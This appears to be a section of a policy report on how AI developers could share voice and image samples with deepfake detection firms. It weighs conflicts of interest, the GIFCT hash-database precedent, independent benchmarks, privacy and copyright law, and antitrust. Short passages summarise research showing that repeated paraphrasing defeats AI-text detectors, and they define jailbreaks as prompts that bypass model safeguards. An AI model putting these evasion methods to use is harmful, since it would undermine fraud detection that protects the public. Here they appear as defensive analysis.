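OpenAI described how it approached the choice of who could use its image classifier in a case study for Partnership on AI, a nonprofit that publishes guidelines on synthetic media. It announced the classifier, which detects images made by DALL·E 3, in October 2023. Anyone can read an image's metadata, but only people OpenAI approved could use the classifier. OpenAI planned to start with "trusted" testers such as journalists, online platforms and researchers. It said Partnership on AI's guidelines didn't help it decide who should have access, and called this an open question.

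OpenAI had sensible reasons to start small. The tool was experimental, and people might expect too much of it. But the case study gives no criteria for whom to trust, and its examples of possible testers don't include commercial detection firms. One of OpenAI's stated goals was to strengthen its position as a leader in the ethical use of AI. Partnership on AI's *How OpenAI is building disclosure into every DALL-E image* also includes public perception among the trade-offs OpenAI considered. A developer with that goal has some reason to prefer friendly testers, though nothing in the case study suggests that OpenAI chose its testers for that reason.

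A developer could also supply samples that make its generator look easy to detect. Suppose a detector catches 99% of clean clips in a generator's ready-made voices, but 60% of noisy clips that imitate real people. If 95% of the developer's samples are clean, the detector will catch about 97% of the samples held back from training for testing. If fraudsters use noisy imitations in 80% of their calls, it will catch only about 68% of those fraudsters' calls.

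A developer could supply unrepresentative samples without intending to deceive, because clean clips in standard voices are the easiest to produce. Such samples can make a detector seem more accurate than it is. *Deepfake-Eval-2024* (Chandra, Murtfeldt and colleagues, 2025) found that leading detectors were much less accurate on fakes that had circulated in 2024 than on earlier test collections. A detection firm is better protected if it can use the generator directly, as Pindrop did with NVIDIA's model, because it can then choose the voices and recording conditions.

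### Money and publicity

A developer could also gain influence by buying a stake in a detection firm or becoming one of its largest customers. ElevenLabs told Bloomberg that its deal with Reality Defender involved no money. Instead, Reality Defender got speech and access to models, and ElevenLabs could use Reality Defender's tools to help prevent misuse of its products. This avoids the most obvious conflict of interest, but Reality Defender still stands to lose what it receives from ElevenLabs if the relationship ends.

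Burt (2026), in *KPMG investment in Reality Defender backs hiring spree to fight deepfakes*, reports that the accounting and consulting firm KPMG took a minority stake in Reality Defender in September 2026. KPMG plans to build the detection technology into its own services. Because KPMG's clients want to stop fraud, its investment may make Reality Defender less dependent on AI developers, though less so if KPMG also earns large fees from those developers. A firm with no developer among its shareholders can still rely on one for data, so ownership is only a partial guide to independence.

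The Reality Defender deal also came at a useful time for ElevenLabs, which announced it in an election year, a few months after the robocall. The company had a real weakness to fix, because its own classifier had failed to recognise the raw recording. But announcing a partnership can improve a company's reputation long before anyone knows whether the partnership has improved detection.

### Whether customers would notice

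The risk of losing paying customers could keep detection firms independent of developers, but only if customers find out when a firm misses fakes.

Suppose a bank gets 1,000 calls a year that use a synthetic voice. Its detector catches 85% of them and misses 150, while a more independent rival would catch 95% and miss 50. Some missed calls do no damage because another check stops the payment. Others lead to a complaint, but nobody establishes that the voice was synthetic. If the bank confirms one miss in ten, it learns of 15 misses, compared with five if it had used the rival. But it uses only one detector, so it doesn't know the rival's figure, and it doesn't know how many synthetic calls it received in total.

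False alarms are easier to notice than misses because genuine customers complain when the bank blocks them. Commercial pressure is therefore likely to reduce false alarms more than misses.

The bank could test detectors itself by buying 100 clips from each of several generators, playing them over its own phone lines and running two detectors on the recordings. At the rates above, one detector would miss about 15 clips in every 100 and the other about five, a difference the bank would usually notice. A large bank can easily afford this, but a small newsroom may not have the time or skill.

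Even a bank that tests detectors carefully pays for warnings about its own calls, not for public criticism of AI developers. So competition for customers may keep a firm's detector accurate, but it gives the firm little reason to speak frankly in public about a developer's failings.

### The terrorist-content database

The closest precedent is the database of terrorist images and videos run by the Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism (GIFCT), an organisation that technology companies founded and still largely control. *The Rise of Content Cartels* (Douek, 2020) traces the database's origins to PhotoDNA, a tool from 2009 that recognises known images of child sexual abuse by their hashes. Social media companies hesitated to build something similar for terrorist material because people disagree much more about what counts as terrorism. After the attacks in Paris and Brussels, European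 lawmakers threatened to legislate if companies didn't act voluntarily. The companies announced a shared database at the end of 2016, and Facebook, Microsoft, Twitter and YouTube founded GIFCT the next year.

If a member company finds a video of an attack, it can add a labelled hash of the video to the database. When someone uploads a matching file to another member's platform, that member decides under its own rules whether to remove it. According to GIFCT's *2025 Annual and Transparency Report* (2026), the database held about 2.4 million hashes of 408,000 distinct items at the end of 2025, and the organisation had 39 members.

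Douek's main objection in 2020 was that nobody outside the group could see what the database contained or who had added an item. If one company wrongly labelled a news report as propaganda, many platforms might remove it, and its author wouldn't know whom to ask for a correction. Small companies rarely had the staff to check every match, so the largest companies in effect made decisions for them. If many platforms removed the same material, the public might think each had decided independently.

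Douek also argued that cooperation gives such decisions a false "patina of legitimacy". After the 2019 attack on two Christchurch mosques, GIFCT's members announced they had added over 800 hashes of the attacker's footage. Outsiders couldn't tell whether some of these came from legitimate news coverage, or how much of the footage the members had missed. Voice-cloning companies' announcements have a similar weakness, since 295 hours of shared speech measures effort rather than results.

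But Douek still saw some value in cooperation. JustPaste.it, a text-sharing site run by one man in Poland, became popular with Islamic State propagandists, and he struggled to moderate posts in Arabic. Without help, he might have had to remove all Arabic content, and joining GIFCT gave him a less drastic option. Douek wanted such arrangements to have independent oversight, audits, measures of accuracy, and appeals that correct the shared database as well as the individual platform's decision. Some people were already calling for a similar database of deepfakes, but Douek warned that many synthetic videos have legitimate uses.

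Eighteen human rights and civil liberties groups made related criticisms that month and refused to apply for seats on GIFCT's new advisory committee because they feared their presence would be "window-dressing". Human Rights Watch (2020) published their letter with a second one, sent in July. The groups worried that governments on the committee would press companies to remove lawful speech, and that automatic removals would destroy evidence of war crimes in places like Syria. They asked for an independent human rights assessment and an outside audit of the material. An audit would require keeping the original files, because nobody can reconstruct a video from its hash.

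GIFCT became an independent nonprofit in 2020 and commissioned a human rights assessment from BSR, a consultancy on responsible business. In *Human Rights Assessment*, Allison-Hope, Andersen and Morgan (2021) found that only companies had decision-making power and that a board of four founding companies wasn't sustainable. They recommended that GIFCT look into outside reviews of the hashes, give researchers access, and consider within two years whether to add people from outside the industry to the board. GIFCT paid for the assessment but BSR kept editorial control, and its findings show that a funded reviewer can still criticise its client.

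GIFCT accepted some of the criticism. In *HRIA Response Letter*, Rasmussen (2021), then GIFCT's director, described a review of its disproportionate focus on Islamist material. The organisation later adopted a human rights policy, broadened the database's criteria and published much more detail about its contents. One of Douek's concerns remains relevant. Douek had called "glorification of terrorist acts" a notoriously vague category, and according to the published details, it accounted for about 76% of the database's behavioural labels at the end of 2025.

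Company control of GIFCT has changed less. Meta, Microsoft and YouTube still sit on the board, and the members elected Discord and Twitch to join them for 2026. The board provides the operating budget, although GIFCT introduced compulsory membership fees in 2025. Only GIFCT and members that have signed an information-sharing agreement can use the database. Members had given feedback on about 2% of the hashes, mostly agreeing with the labels, so this feedback provides little evidence about the accuracy of the other 98%. X, formerly Twitter, left in 2025, which shows that a founder can stop contributing.

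The reforms have defenders. BSR, which has worked for GIFCT, credits GIFCT's public explanations and detailed reports with helping to win its critics' trust. In the annual report for 2024 (GIFCT, 2025), Ghayda Hassan, the departing head of the advisory committee, wrote that GIFCT's model had "demonstrated real value". The next year Hassan's successor, Jonathan Russell, reported that the committee unanimously wanted more dynamic and collaborative exchanges with GIFCT and its board. Global Network Initiative's *Hash Databases, Due Diligence, and the Boundaries of Government Oversight* recognises the new safeguards but calls for continuous checks.

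GIFCT began as an industry project, so it is better evidence of how hard it is to make an industry body independent later than of how companies capture an independent one. In the years after the 2020 letters, outsiders gained much more information and an advisory role, but no votes on the board.

### Tests that developers don't control

WITNESS, which helps people use video to defend human rights, was one of the groups that refused to join GIFCT's committee. In 2025 it created a public test for detectors with Microsoft and Northwestern University. *Introducing the MNW Benchmark for AI Forensics* (Roca, Postiglione and colleagues, 2025) describes a collection of more than 50,000 synthetic images, videos and audio clips, along with real cases that journalists and human rights workers had sent to WITNESS for analysis.

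Researchers at Northwestern and Microsoft produced all the synthetic samples themselves, so no outside developer could choose flattering ones. Northwestern generated 250 audio clips with each of 40 speech systems, then made three altered versions of every clip by adding two kinds of noise or changing its speed, for a total of 40,000 clips. Microsoft made the images and videos, including 250 images from each of 43 generators.

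The benchmark is still not fully independent of the industry. Microsoft sells generative AI and hosts the benchmark's page, last updated in spring 2026, on its own site. Northwestern's laboratory runs a detection service for journalists, which would have an advantage in a comparison based on its own clips. Roca and colleagues also invite developers to contribute samples from new models, which would help keep the collection current but could bring back the selection problem unless the researchers also generated some samples themselves. Shared control offers some protection, since four of the paper's 13 authors come from each of the three organisations.

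The larger problem is that anyone can download the test. The terms forbid training on it, but Roca and colleagues admit they can't prevent this, and they advise buyers not to use the collection to evaluate commercial detectors. A firm that had trained on the clips could score almost perfectly and still fail on new ones. The audio also meets only some of a bank's needs. Half the original clips last less than about three seconds, the alterations don't include phone compression, and the generated clips are all fake, so they can't be used to measure how often a detector flags genuine callers.

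Other tests avoid some of these problems. The Hacker News' *Purdue University's Real-World Deepfake Detection Benchmark Raises the Bar for Enterprise Models* (2025) describes a test that uses material from real incidents on social platforms, so no developer chose the samples. Buyers would be better served by a test whose organisers keep the files private and replace them regularly, as the organisers of the early spam-filter tests did with private email.

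### Terms that would protect a detector

A contract between a developer and a detection firm could deal with most of the risks directly:

- **Ending the deal.** The firm can keep using samples it has already received, and the developer must give several months' notice before it stops sending more.
- **Publication.** The firm can publish its error rates and name the generator behind a fake. The developer can ask for a fixed delay, such as 60 days, to fix a weakness, but it can't veto publication.
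- **Choice of samples.** The firm can generate its own clips in the voices, languages and conditions it chooses.
- **Money.** Both sides disclose payments, shareholdings and the share of the firm's revenue that comes from the developer.

These terms would still let the developer choose a friendly partner. To prevent this, it could offer the same samples on the same day to every firm that meets published conditions, and explain any refusal in writing. To punish a critic, it would then have to break its own rules or end the programme for everyone, and other firms would notice in either case. Wider distribution would add little risk of helping attackers, as long as the developer shared ordinary output samples and not watermark keys.

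A nonprofit or public body could collect samples from many developers, distribute them to detection firms and keep some back for private tests. A firm could then criticise one developer without losing its supply of samples. Nonprofits already do something similar for images of child sexual abuse. In the United States, the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children runs a hash database that companies use to block known images, and Britain's Internet Watch Foundation runs another.

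Douek's account of these bodies shows that an intermediary needs safeguards too. In 2008 the British foundation wrongly listed the cover of an album by the rock band Scorpions. Internet providers blocked a Wikipedia page about the band, and most people in Britain temporarily couldn't edit Wikipedia. A 2013 human rights audit found that the foundation's appeals process and the independence of its inspections were "insufficiently robust". The American centre has faced questions about its close relationship with technology companies.

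An intermediary for voice samples would have less power than these organisations, because it would supply training material but not decide what to block. It could still favour a developer that paid most of its costs, or a government that appointed its managers. To reduce this risk, developers could pay compulsory fees set by a fixed formula and have no seats on its board, and detection firms could take complaints about access or test results to someone appointed by neither the developers nor the government.

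## Privacy and the rights of people in the data

A nonprofit that collected voice samples from developers and shared them with detection firms would be handling recordings that sound like real people, many of whom might never know. Its legal options would depend largely on whose data the recordings contained.

| What a developer could share | Whose data it contains |
|---|---|
| Samples made for a detector, in invented voices | Usually nobody's |
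| Samples made for a detector, in cloned voices | The person whose voice the developer cloned |
| Logs of what customers made | The customer and anyone the customer named, described, pictured or imitated |
| Account-level abuse signals | The account holder, who may be innocent |
| Hashes of outputs | The same people as the outputs, in a form that is hard to read back |
| Watermark keys | Nobody's, unless each customer has a separate key |
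| The generator's training set | Writers, artists, speakers and people in photographs |

Samples made for a detector are the easiest to share. A developer can write harmless scripts and have its model read them aloud, so the recordings contain no customer's words. If the model clones a real person's voice, that person's rights still matter, because acquaintances could recognise it.

Logs are far more revealing. OpenAI's *Fighting the New York Times' invasion of user privacy* (2025) lists files, passwords and other credentials, and payment information among the things people entrust to ChatGPT. The Decoder reports that one log often contains more than 5,000 words. A voice company's logs might include a recording of someone's dying parent as well as a fraudster's script. Logs also involve people who never used the service, such as the lawyer whose voice fraudsters imitated in the Fideuram case.

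### Purpose limits and voiceprints

Under the purpose limitation rule in the GDPR, the EU's general data protection law, a company that collects personal data for one purpose can't freely use it for another. Suppose a customer uploads her voice to narrate a podcast, and the company later wants to give the recording to a detection firm. Unless she consents or a specific law allows it, the company must show that the new use is compatible with the original one. It has to consider what she could reasonably expect, how sensitive the recording is and what safeguards would protect it.

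The GDPR treats scientific research as a compatible purpose if the researchers apply suitable safeguards, so sharing data with a university may be easier than sharing it with a company that sells detectors. The GDPR also recognises fraud prevention as a legitimate interest, but the developer must still weigh that interest against its customers' rights and share no more than necessary.

A developer could try to avoid the problem by mentioning such sharing in its terms of use. MediaPost's *OpenAI Pushes Judge To Throw Out Privacy Suit* (2026) reports that OpenAI used this defence in an American case, arguing that its terms and privacy policy tell users it may disclose their prompts to third parties. Law360's *OpenAI Users Say 'Strangers' Review Millions Of Private Chats* describes a proposed class action over reviews of chats by outside companies. A developer that sent chats to a detection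 firm could face similar lawsuits. In the EU, accepting general terms usually isn't valid consent, because consent must be specific and freely given.

The GDPR has stricter rules for biometric data that a company uses to identify someone. A voice recording becomes biometric data when software extracts measurements that can single out the speaker, as a bank's voiceprint system does. A classifier that only estimates whether a voice is synthetic doesn't need to identify the speaker, so the stricter rules probably don't apply. They are more likely to apply to a tool that compares a caller's voice with stored recordings of the real customer.

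Illinois has a stricter law on voiceprints, the Biometric Information Privacy Act of 2008. A private company must get a person's written permission before collecting a voiceprint and, in most cases, consent before disclosing it. It can't sell the voiceprint or otherwise profit from it, even with consent. People can sue for $1,000 if the violation was negligent and $5,000 if it was reckless or intentional. A developer that negligently shared the voiceprints of 2,000 Illinois residents could owe $2 million, or $10 million if it acted recklessly.

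The Illinois law exempts banks that are subject to federal financial privacy rules, but a bank's detection firm may not be exempt. A plain recording isn't necessarily a voiceprint, so a developer that shared numerical features instead of audio to protect speakers would face greater legal risk if those features could identify someone.

### Copyright in the training set

A generator's training set also contains other people's work. The New York Times and other publishers are suing OpenAI for copyright infringement and assert rights in 10.8 million works. Rijo's *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* (2026) reported in early November that the publishers were still waiting for a ruling that could decide whether OpenAI's training was fair use, the American doctrine that permits some copying without permission. AFP's *US government sides with OpenAI in New York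 Times copyright lawsuit* (2026) reports that the Trump administration supports OpenAI.

OpenAI's *Reporting the facts about the New York Times' lawsuit* cites two 2025 rulings, in cases against Anthropic and Meta, that found training to be fair use. Both rulings were narrower than OpenAI's summary suggests. The judge in the Anthropic case did not accept that the company could keep a permanent library of pirated books, and Anthropic later agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle. The judge in the Meta case wrote that training without permission would be illegal in many circumstances.

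Even if courts find that OpenAI's training was fair use, it won't necessarily have the right to give copies of the training set to a detection firm, because sharing copies is a separate act from training on them. The firm would have a decent fair-use argument, since a fraud detector doesn't substitute for a newspaper or an audiobook. But publishers could demand the firm's copy as evidence in their next lawsuit, which gives the developer a strong reason not to share it. Withholding the training set would do little harm to detection, because samples of a generator's output are much more useful to a classifier.

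### Why abuse images are different

Consent and contracts can't make it lawful to share images of child sexual abuse. According to a government factsheet on the UK's *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, creating, possessing or distributing them is illegal, even when AI made them. If a company found that its image model could produce such material, it couldn't lawfully send examples to a detection firm. Hanson (2025) explained in *Letter from Lord Hanson to Lord Davies detailing government amendments* that companies either couldn't legally test their models for this or faced significant legal risk if they did. As a result, developers couldn't tell when their safeguards had failed.

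Organisations share hashes of child sexual abuse images so that companies can block matching uploads. American law lets the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children give companies hashes from the reports it receives, but not the images.

Hash matching, however, finds only known images. British police keep a database of millions of files, and border officers can scan a phone for them in about 15 seconds, but according to the factsheet, the scan misses anything not yet in the database. A newly generated image has no entry there, so hash matching is weakest against the output of AI models. Britain's Internet Watch Foundation identified 3,443 AI-generated abuse videos in 2025. The percentage increase in the factsheet implies that it found 13 the year before. A classifier could recognise new material, but few organisations can lawfully hold the images needed to train one.

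The UK is now preparing to allow some testing. The *Crime and Policing Act 2026* became law on 29 April, and since 29 June, section 111 has let ministers create a legal defence for authorised testers. Ministers must make regulations and then authorise testers before anyone is protected. They can also set conditions, charge fees and make it a crime to break the conditions. A memorandum published by UK Parliament describes the intended users as organisations with a legitimate need to test such technology to prevent crimes.

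The defence covers testing whether a tool was made to produce illegal material or can be used to produce it, so a child-protection group could check a new image model before release. It does not seem to cover training a classifier on the resulting images or giving them to a detection firm. Depending on the regulations, a tester might be able to run a firm's classifier during an authorised test and report how many images it missed.

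The Act also creates an offence of making, possessing or supplying an image generator designed to produce child abuse material, with a maximum sentence of five years. That offence was not yet in force in August 2026.

### What the EU Code allows in logs

The EU Code limits what companies can record if they choose to keep logs or fingerprints of their outputs. WSGR Data Advisor's *EU Commission Publishes AI Transparency Code of Practice* (2026) describes a fingerprint as a condensed description, similar to a hash, that can still match the content after someone has altered it. Bontcheva and colleagues suggest logging text and fingerprinting sound and images.

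Companies that use either method must record only outputs, limit how long they keep logs, and delete the logs as soon as they have served their purpose. They must also comply with data protection law and protect journalists' sources. The Code states that none of this creates a general commitment to keep prompts or monitor what users do.

Recording only outputs gives limited privacy protection, because outputs can repeat private details from prompts. If someone asks a chatbot to summarise a medical letter, the summary contains the diagnosis. Leaving out prompts also makes a log less useful to investigators. A cloned voice saying "please make the transfer today" could come from a fraudster or a film-maker, and the prompt might show which.

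Users must also have control over what the company logs and how long it keeps the data. This is good for privacy, but a fraudster who can switch logging off will presumably do so. WSGR Data Advisor points out that the Code gives little detail on how these measures should work, so companies may interpret them differently.

### Twenty million ChatGPT conversations

The publishers suing OpenAI asked for 120 million conversations to find out how often ChatGPT had reproduced their articles. OpenAI proposed a sample of 20 million. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI to Appeal Ruling to Turn Over ChatGPT User Logs* (2025) reports that the sample was random, covered December 2022 to November 2024, and did not affect business or API customers.

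OpenAI then objected to handing over the whole sample. It wanted to search for relevant conversations and produce only those, but Magistrate Judge Ona Wang refused. According to Data Privacy and Security Insider's *When Chats Become Evidence* (2026), Wang relied on three safeguards: the sample was far smaller than the tens of billions of logs OpenAI held, OpenAI would remove identifying details, and a court order restricted how the publishers could use the material. ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation* reports that District Judge Sidney Stein upheld the decision in January 2026 and rejected OpenAI's privacy argument. OpenAI says it complied and added controls to stop the publishers from copying or printing conversations that weren't directly relevant.

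Removing names only partly protects people. Suppose a user gives her name and email address, then writes that she is the only midwife on a small island and is being treated for depression. Without the name and email address, a stranger can't easily look her up, but anyone on the island would recognise her. The software would also miss some details. If each of the 20 million conversations contained one identifying detail and the software removed 99.9% of them, 20,000 would remain.

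Removing too much creates a different problem. According to News Plaintiffs (2026), the publishers' joint request for sanctions against OpenAI, the company's AI tool made more than 19 billion redactions in the first version, or about 950 per conversation on average. Whitford and Rubenfeld (2026), in *Volume of redactions in ChatGPT discovery logs ‘mindboggling,’ US judge says*, report that Wang told OpenAI to redo the work quickly and redact less.

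In March, Wang ordered OpenAI to produce another 88 million logs (Bloomberg Law, *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit*, 2026). The publishers also accuse OpenAI of hiding evidence. They allege that it already had 78 million conversations with identities removed while it told the court that removing identities would be slow and expensive (O'Brien and Noveck, *News outlets urge judge to sanction OpenAI in high-stakes AI copyright fight*, 2026). If this is true, cost is a weaker objection to preparing logs for outsiders than OpenAI suggested, but the privacy risk is the same.

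A detection firm would have similar trouble with redacted logs. If software replaced every name in a collection of scam messages, the firm could no longer see which banks the fraudsters were impersonating. A classifier might also learn to recognise the replacement marks instead of the AI-written text. Voice recordings are harder to anonymise because the voice itself can identify the speaker. Tools that disguise a voice usually generate the speech again, which can erase the original generator's traces and add new ones. A genuine recording disguised this way would no longer be a good example of genuine speech.

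The court's decision gives little support for sharing logs voluntarily. The publishers needed real conversations as evidence of what ChatGPT had told people, whereas a detection firm can usually train on samples made for the purpose. The publishers' lawyers are also bound by a court order, while a detection firm might be bound only by a contract. *Judge Orders OpenAI To Give Lawyers 20 Million Private Chats*, an opinion piece, objects that nobody asked or notified the people whose conversations OpenAI had to hand over. A developer that shared logs by choice would have less excuse for not asking or notifying its users.

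### Less intrusive ways to share

The simplest alternative is to make samples with invented voices. A detector can learn many of a generator's traces from these without being trained on any real person's voice. However, fraudsters often imitate a specific person, and a model may leave different traces when it copies a voice from a short recording. A detector trained only on invented voices could therefore miss some clones. The firm can measure this loss by testing the detector on a small set of cloned voices from people who have consented to this use.

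Using consenting speakers also lets the firm compare genuine and cloned speech from the same person. The main drawback is that a few hundred paid volunteers can't represent every accent, age and health condition among a bank's customers, and Huang and colleagues found that more varied sources of genuine speech made detectors more accurate. The consent must cover cloning the voice and sharing the results. If consent is the legal basis under the GDPR, a speaker can withdraw it later, and the firm may then have to delete the recordings and retrain its detector.

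Hash matching keeps customers' recordings private but misses many clips that have passed through a phone line. But hashes of short texts offer little privacy. Someone who suspects that a colleague used AI to write "I resign with immediate effect" can hash that sentence and look for it in a shared list. A developer can reduce this risk by keeping the list to itself and limiting how many queries it answers.

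When companies check suspicious content, the EU Code encourages them to accept a derivative that doesn't reveal the content's meaning, where this is technically feasible. A bank could then convert a call into numerical features on its own computers and send only those to the developer. The features would have to hide what the caller said but preserve the watermark, and if part of the watermark signal were lost, the check would miss more fakes.

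Another option is for the detection firm to give the developer its software. The developer runs it on real logs and returns the error rates or a retrained classifier. The firm never receives the logs, but it can't listen to the clips its detector got wrong, so it may not understand the errors. It also has to trust the developer not to use the classifier to make its generated voices harder to detect. A retrained classifier might still contain some information about individual recordings, so the firm would need to protect it.

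The copyright case shows how difficult such an arrangement can be when the two sides don't trust each other. OpenAI let the publishers inspect its training data on laptops in a room in San Francisco. The publishers say there were nearly a dozen disruptions in the first week, and that OpenAI refused to install some of their software and later erased their programs and search results from one machine. OpenAI replies that the publishers had requested the change that caused the loss and only needed to run their searches again. A neutral organisation could host the data and the detector instead, but people would then have to trust it with their logs.

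For text, the developer can search its stored outputs, as Knott and colleagues propose. Krishna, Song and colleagues tested this in *Paraphrasing Evades Detectors of AI-Generated Text* (2023), using one model to reword text that other models had written. At a false positive rate of 1%, one leading detector caught 70.3% of the AI-written text before rewording and 4.6% after. Searching a database of 15 million stored outputs by meaning still found 80% to 97% of the reworded passages at the same false positive rate.

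Later in 2023, Sadasivan, Kumar and colleagues showed in *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?* that rewording a passage several times made this search much less effective. They also warned that storing users' conversations threatened their privacy. The EU Code's rules on deletion reduce that threat but limit what a search can find. Suppose victims report 1,000 scam emails, 400 of them within 30 days of the fraudster generating the text, and the search recognises 90% of the texts still in the log. A developer that deletes its logs after 30 days will recognise 360 of the emails, while one that keeps everything will recognise 900.

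## Whether antitrust law stands in the way

Even a developer that has every right to share its recordings must comply with antitrust law, which restricts agreements between companies. AI companies often cite this law as a reason they don't cooperate more on safety. The antitrust risk of sharing synthetic speech samples depends mainly on who shares them with whom.

In a vertical agreement, companies at different stages of a supply chain deal with each other, as when a voice-cloning company supplies generated speech to a detection firm. The main worry is that the deal shuts out rival detection firms. If only one detection firm can get speech from an important generator, banks may have to buy their detector from that firm even if it charges more.

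Horizontal agreements, in which competitors cooperate, for instance by pooling their samples, carry more antitrust risks. At a meeting about fraud, someone might mention a planned price or launch date. The companies might all agree to refuse the same customer, leaving that customer with no other supplier. Or they might adopt a safety standard that costs each member €200,000 a year, which is 0.02% of revenue for a company with revenue of €1 billion but 10% for a start-up with revenue of €2 million.

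### How the American and European tests work

Section 1 of the US Sherman Act bans agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts condemn a few kinds automatically, such as price-fixing between competitors. They judge most others under the rule of reason, usually in three steps. First, the challenger must show that the agreement substantially harms competition in some market. The companies can then show that it helps competition, for example by leading to a better product. If they do, the challenger can still win by showing that the companies could have achieved the same benefit in a less harmful way.

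Suppose five voice-cloning companies pool samples and agree that each will release at most one new model a year, so that detectors can keep up. Pooling the samples might well pass the test, but the limit on releases probably wouldn't, because it would give customers fewer products and the companies could improve detectors without it.

A safety purpose alone doesn't make an agreement lawful. In a 1978 case against the National Society of Professional Engineers, the US Supreme Court rejected the society's argument that competition on price would lead to dangerous buildings. In the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026), a survey of antitrust experts, one respondent cites this case as a reason not to weigh safety against lost competition. That is a serious obstacle for companies that want to slow AI development together, but it matters much less for sharing samples, because better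 detectors, and more firms able to sell them, count as benefits under the rule of reason.

Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union prohibits agreements whose object or effect is to restrict competition. If an agreement's object is to restrict competition, as with price-fixing, the authorities don't have to prove any effect. A restrictive agreement can still be legal if it meets four conditions: it improves products or promotes technical progress, consumers get a fair share of the benefit, it restricts competition no more than necessary, and it leaves enough competition in place.

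The European Commission's 2023 guidelines on cooperation between competitors treat sharing future prices as especially serious and also warn about sharing plans for new products. A company can break the rules by disclosing its plans to a rival that discloses nothing in return, or by sending them through a third party. Old, aggregated or genuinely public information is much safer.

By this standard, speech from a generator already on sale is fairly harmless, because a competitor could learn the same things by opening an account. Speech from an unreleased generator is more sensitive, because it shows what the product will be able to do and suggests that a launch is near.

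The penalties help explain why company lawyers are cautious even about exchanges that are probably legal. The European Commission can fine a company up to 10% of its worldwide turnover, and private plaintiffs in the United States can claim three times their losses.

### What the United States did for cybersecurity

American companies once had the same worry about exchanging information on cyberattacks. In April 2014 the Department of Justice and the Federal Trade Commission, which enforce federal antitrust law, responded with a joint statement. Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* quotes the agencies' view that antitrust law is not, and should not be, "a roadblock to legitimate cybersecurity information sharing". They reasoned that such information is usually technical and very different from prices or business plans. The same is true of most voice samples,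 although the statement doesn't mention them.

The statement described how two agencies intended to enforce the law, but it couldn't stop a private company or a state government from suing. Congress went further in the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015. The law firm Mayer Brown (2025) explains that the Act exempts companies from antitrust law when they share "cyber threat indicators and defensive measures". According to Just Security, the Act may have changed little about what was legal but gave companies much more certainty. VirusTotal and the Cyber Threat Alliance both started before the exemption existed, which supports that view.

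Companies can no longer assume the exemption will stay in force. It first expired on 30 September 2025. Congress revived it six weeks later, but only until 30 January 2026, according to Davis Wright Tremaine (2025). Orrick's *U.S. Congress reauthorizes cybersecurity information-sharing framework in omnibus bill* (2026) reports that it lapsed again on that date and returned on 3 February. The February law also applied retroactively to the period since the first expiry, as *Congress Reauthorizes CISA 2015 Through September* explains, but companies couldn't have counted on that during the lapses. At the time, Morrison Foerster's *Can Cyber Threat Intelligence Sharing Continue After CISA 2015’s Lapse?* warned of greater legal risk, particularly for sharing between private companies.

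The exemption is in force as of 5 December 2026, and the latest extension lasts until 11 December (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Stopgap funding bill temporarily extends key cyber info-sharing law*). The House version of the annual defence bill would renew it for ten years, but the Senate version would not (Starks, 2026, *Business groups mount fresh campaign for long-term renewal of information sharing law*). Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026) attributes the delay to Senator Rand Paul, who wants any long-term renewal to include a free-speech provision.

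### Whether a cloned voice is a cyber threat indicator

Even a permanent exemption would help with voice samples only if they fit the Act's definitions. A cyber threat indicator is information necessary to describe or identify, for example, a security vulnerability, a way of defeating a security control, or a way of tricking a legitimate user into helping an attacker defeat one. The threat must be to an information system or the data in it. The definition dates from 2015 and doesn't mention synthetic media, so the table gives only a likely reading.

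| What a company shares | Is it a cyber threat indicator? |
|---|---|
| A cloned voice that got past a bank's voiceprint check | Probably, because it shows a way of defeating a security control |
| A cloned voice that persuaded an employee to reveal a password | Probably, because the employee unwittingly helped the attacker get into a system |
| A cloned voice that persuaded an executive to order a payment | Doubtful, because the fraudster deceived a person without attacking a system |
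| A cloned voice in a political robocall | Almost certainly not |
| Harmless scripts that a developer's model read aloud to train a detector | Doubtful, because no attack has taken place |

The Fideuram fraud seems to belong in the third row. For the last row, a developer could point out that cloned voices are known to defeat voiceprint systems, and that a detector needs examples to identify them. But it would be hard to argue that 295 hours of harmless speech are "necessary" to describe the method. The developer might do better to rely instead on the part of the exemption that covers assistance in preventing a cybersecurity threat. The finished detector might also count as a defensive measure. Both arguments still require a threat to an information system, whereas many voice frauds work by persuading a person.

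The Act also requires companies to remove personal information they know isn't directly related to a threat. This may make it hard to share a recording in which a model imitates a real person. The exemption therefore suits a bank reporting an attack better than a developer supplying training samples, and a cautious lawyer wouldn't rely on it to set up a shared pool of samples.

### What developers share with each other

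The main channel between the largest developers is the Frontier Model Forum, an industry nonprofit whose members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* describes a voluntary agreement that all the members signed in March 2025. It covers:

- flaws in AI models, such as jailbreaks, which are prompts that get around a model's safeguards
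- threats to the models, including attempts to gain unauthorised access or manipulate them
- capabilities that could cause large-scale harm, such as help with biological weapons or cyberattacks

Voice fraud isn't on the list. The closest item in the announcement is that the Forum helped notify researchers at other member companies about OpenAI's threat reports. These notices could help with banned users who move to another company's model, but they don't provide samples for training a detector.

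In February 2026, the Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update* reported that members had exchanged collections of jailbreaks and improved safety procedures under legal arrangements that ensured antitrust compliance. The Forum planned to try sharing with outsiders, starting with other frontier AI companies, so detection firms and banks may have to wait.

The clearest complaints about antitrust law concern distillation, in which one company trains its model on the output of another's. In April, Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026) reported that the three companies were sharing information through the Forum to detect distillation. Just Security quotes the Forum's director, Chris Meserole, as telling Congress that its members had taken "a fairly conservative approach" even to discussing how to identify it. Because of antitrust concerns, they hadn't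 discussed how to counter it at all. In *Written Testimony of Chris Meserole* (2026), he asked for clear guidance on what security information companies may share.

This is good evidence that antitrust worries limit conversations between rivals, but weaker evidence that they keep developers from sharing samples with detectors. Countering distillation might involve several developers cutting off the same customers, which is much closer to an illegal boycott than sharing samples is. ElevenLabs and NVIDIA made their deals with detection firms without a special exemption. Just Security calls antitrust fears a central reason that developers don't collaborate more, but says competitive pressure and personal rivalries may also play a part. Its writers also advised the sponsors of the bill they recommend.

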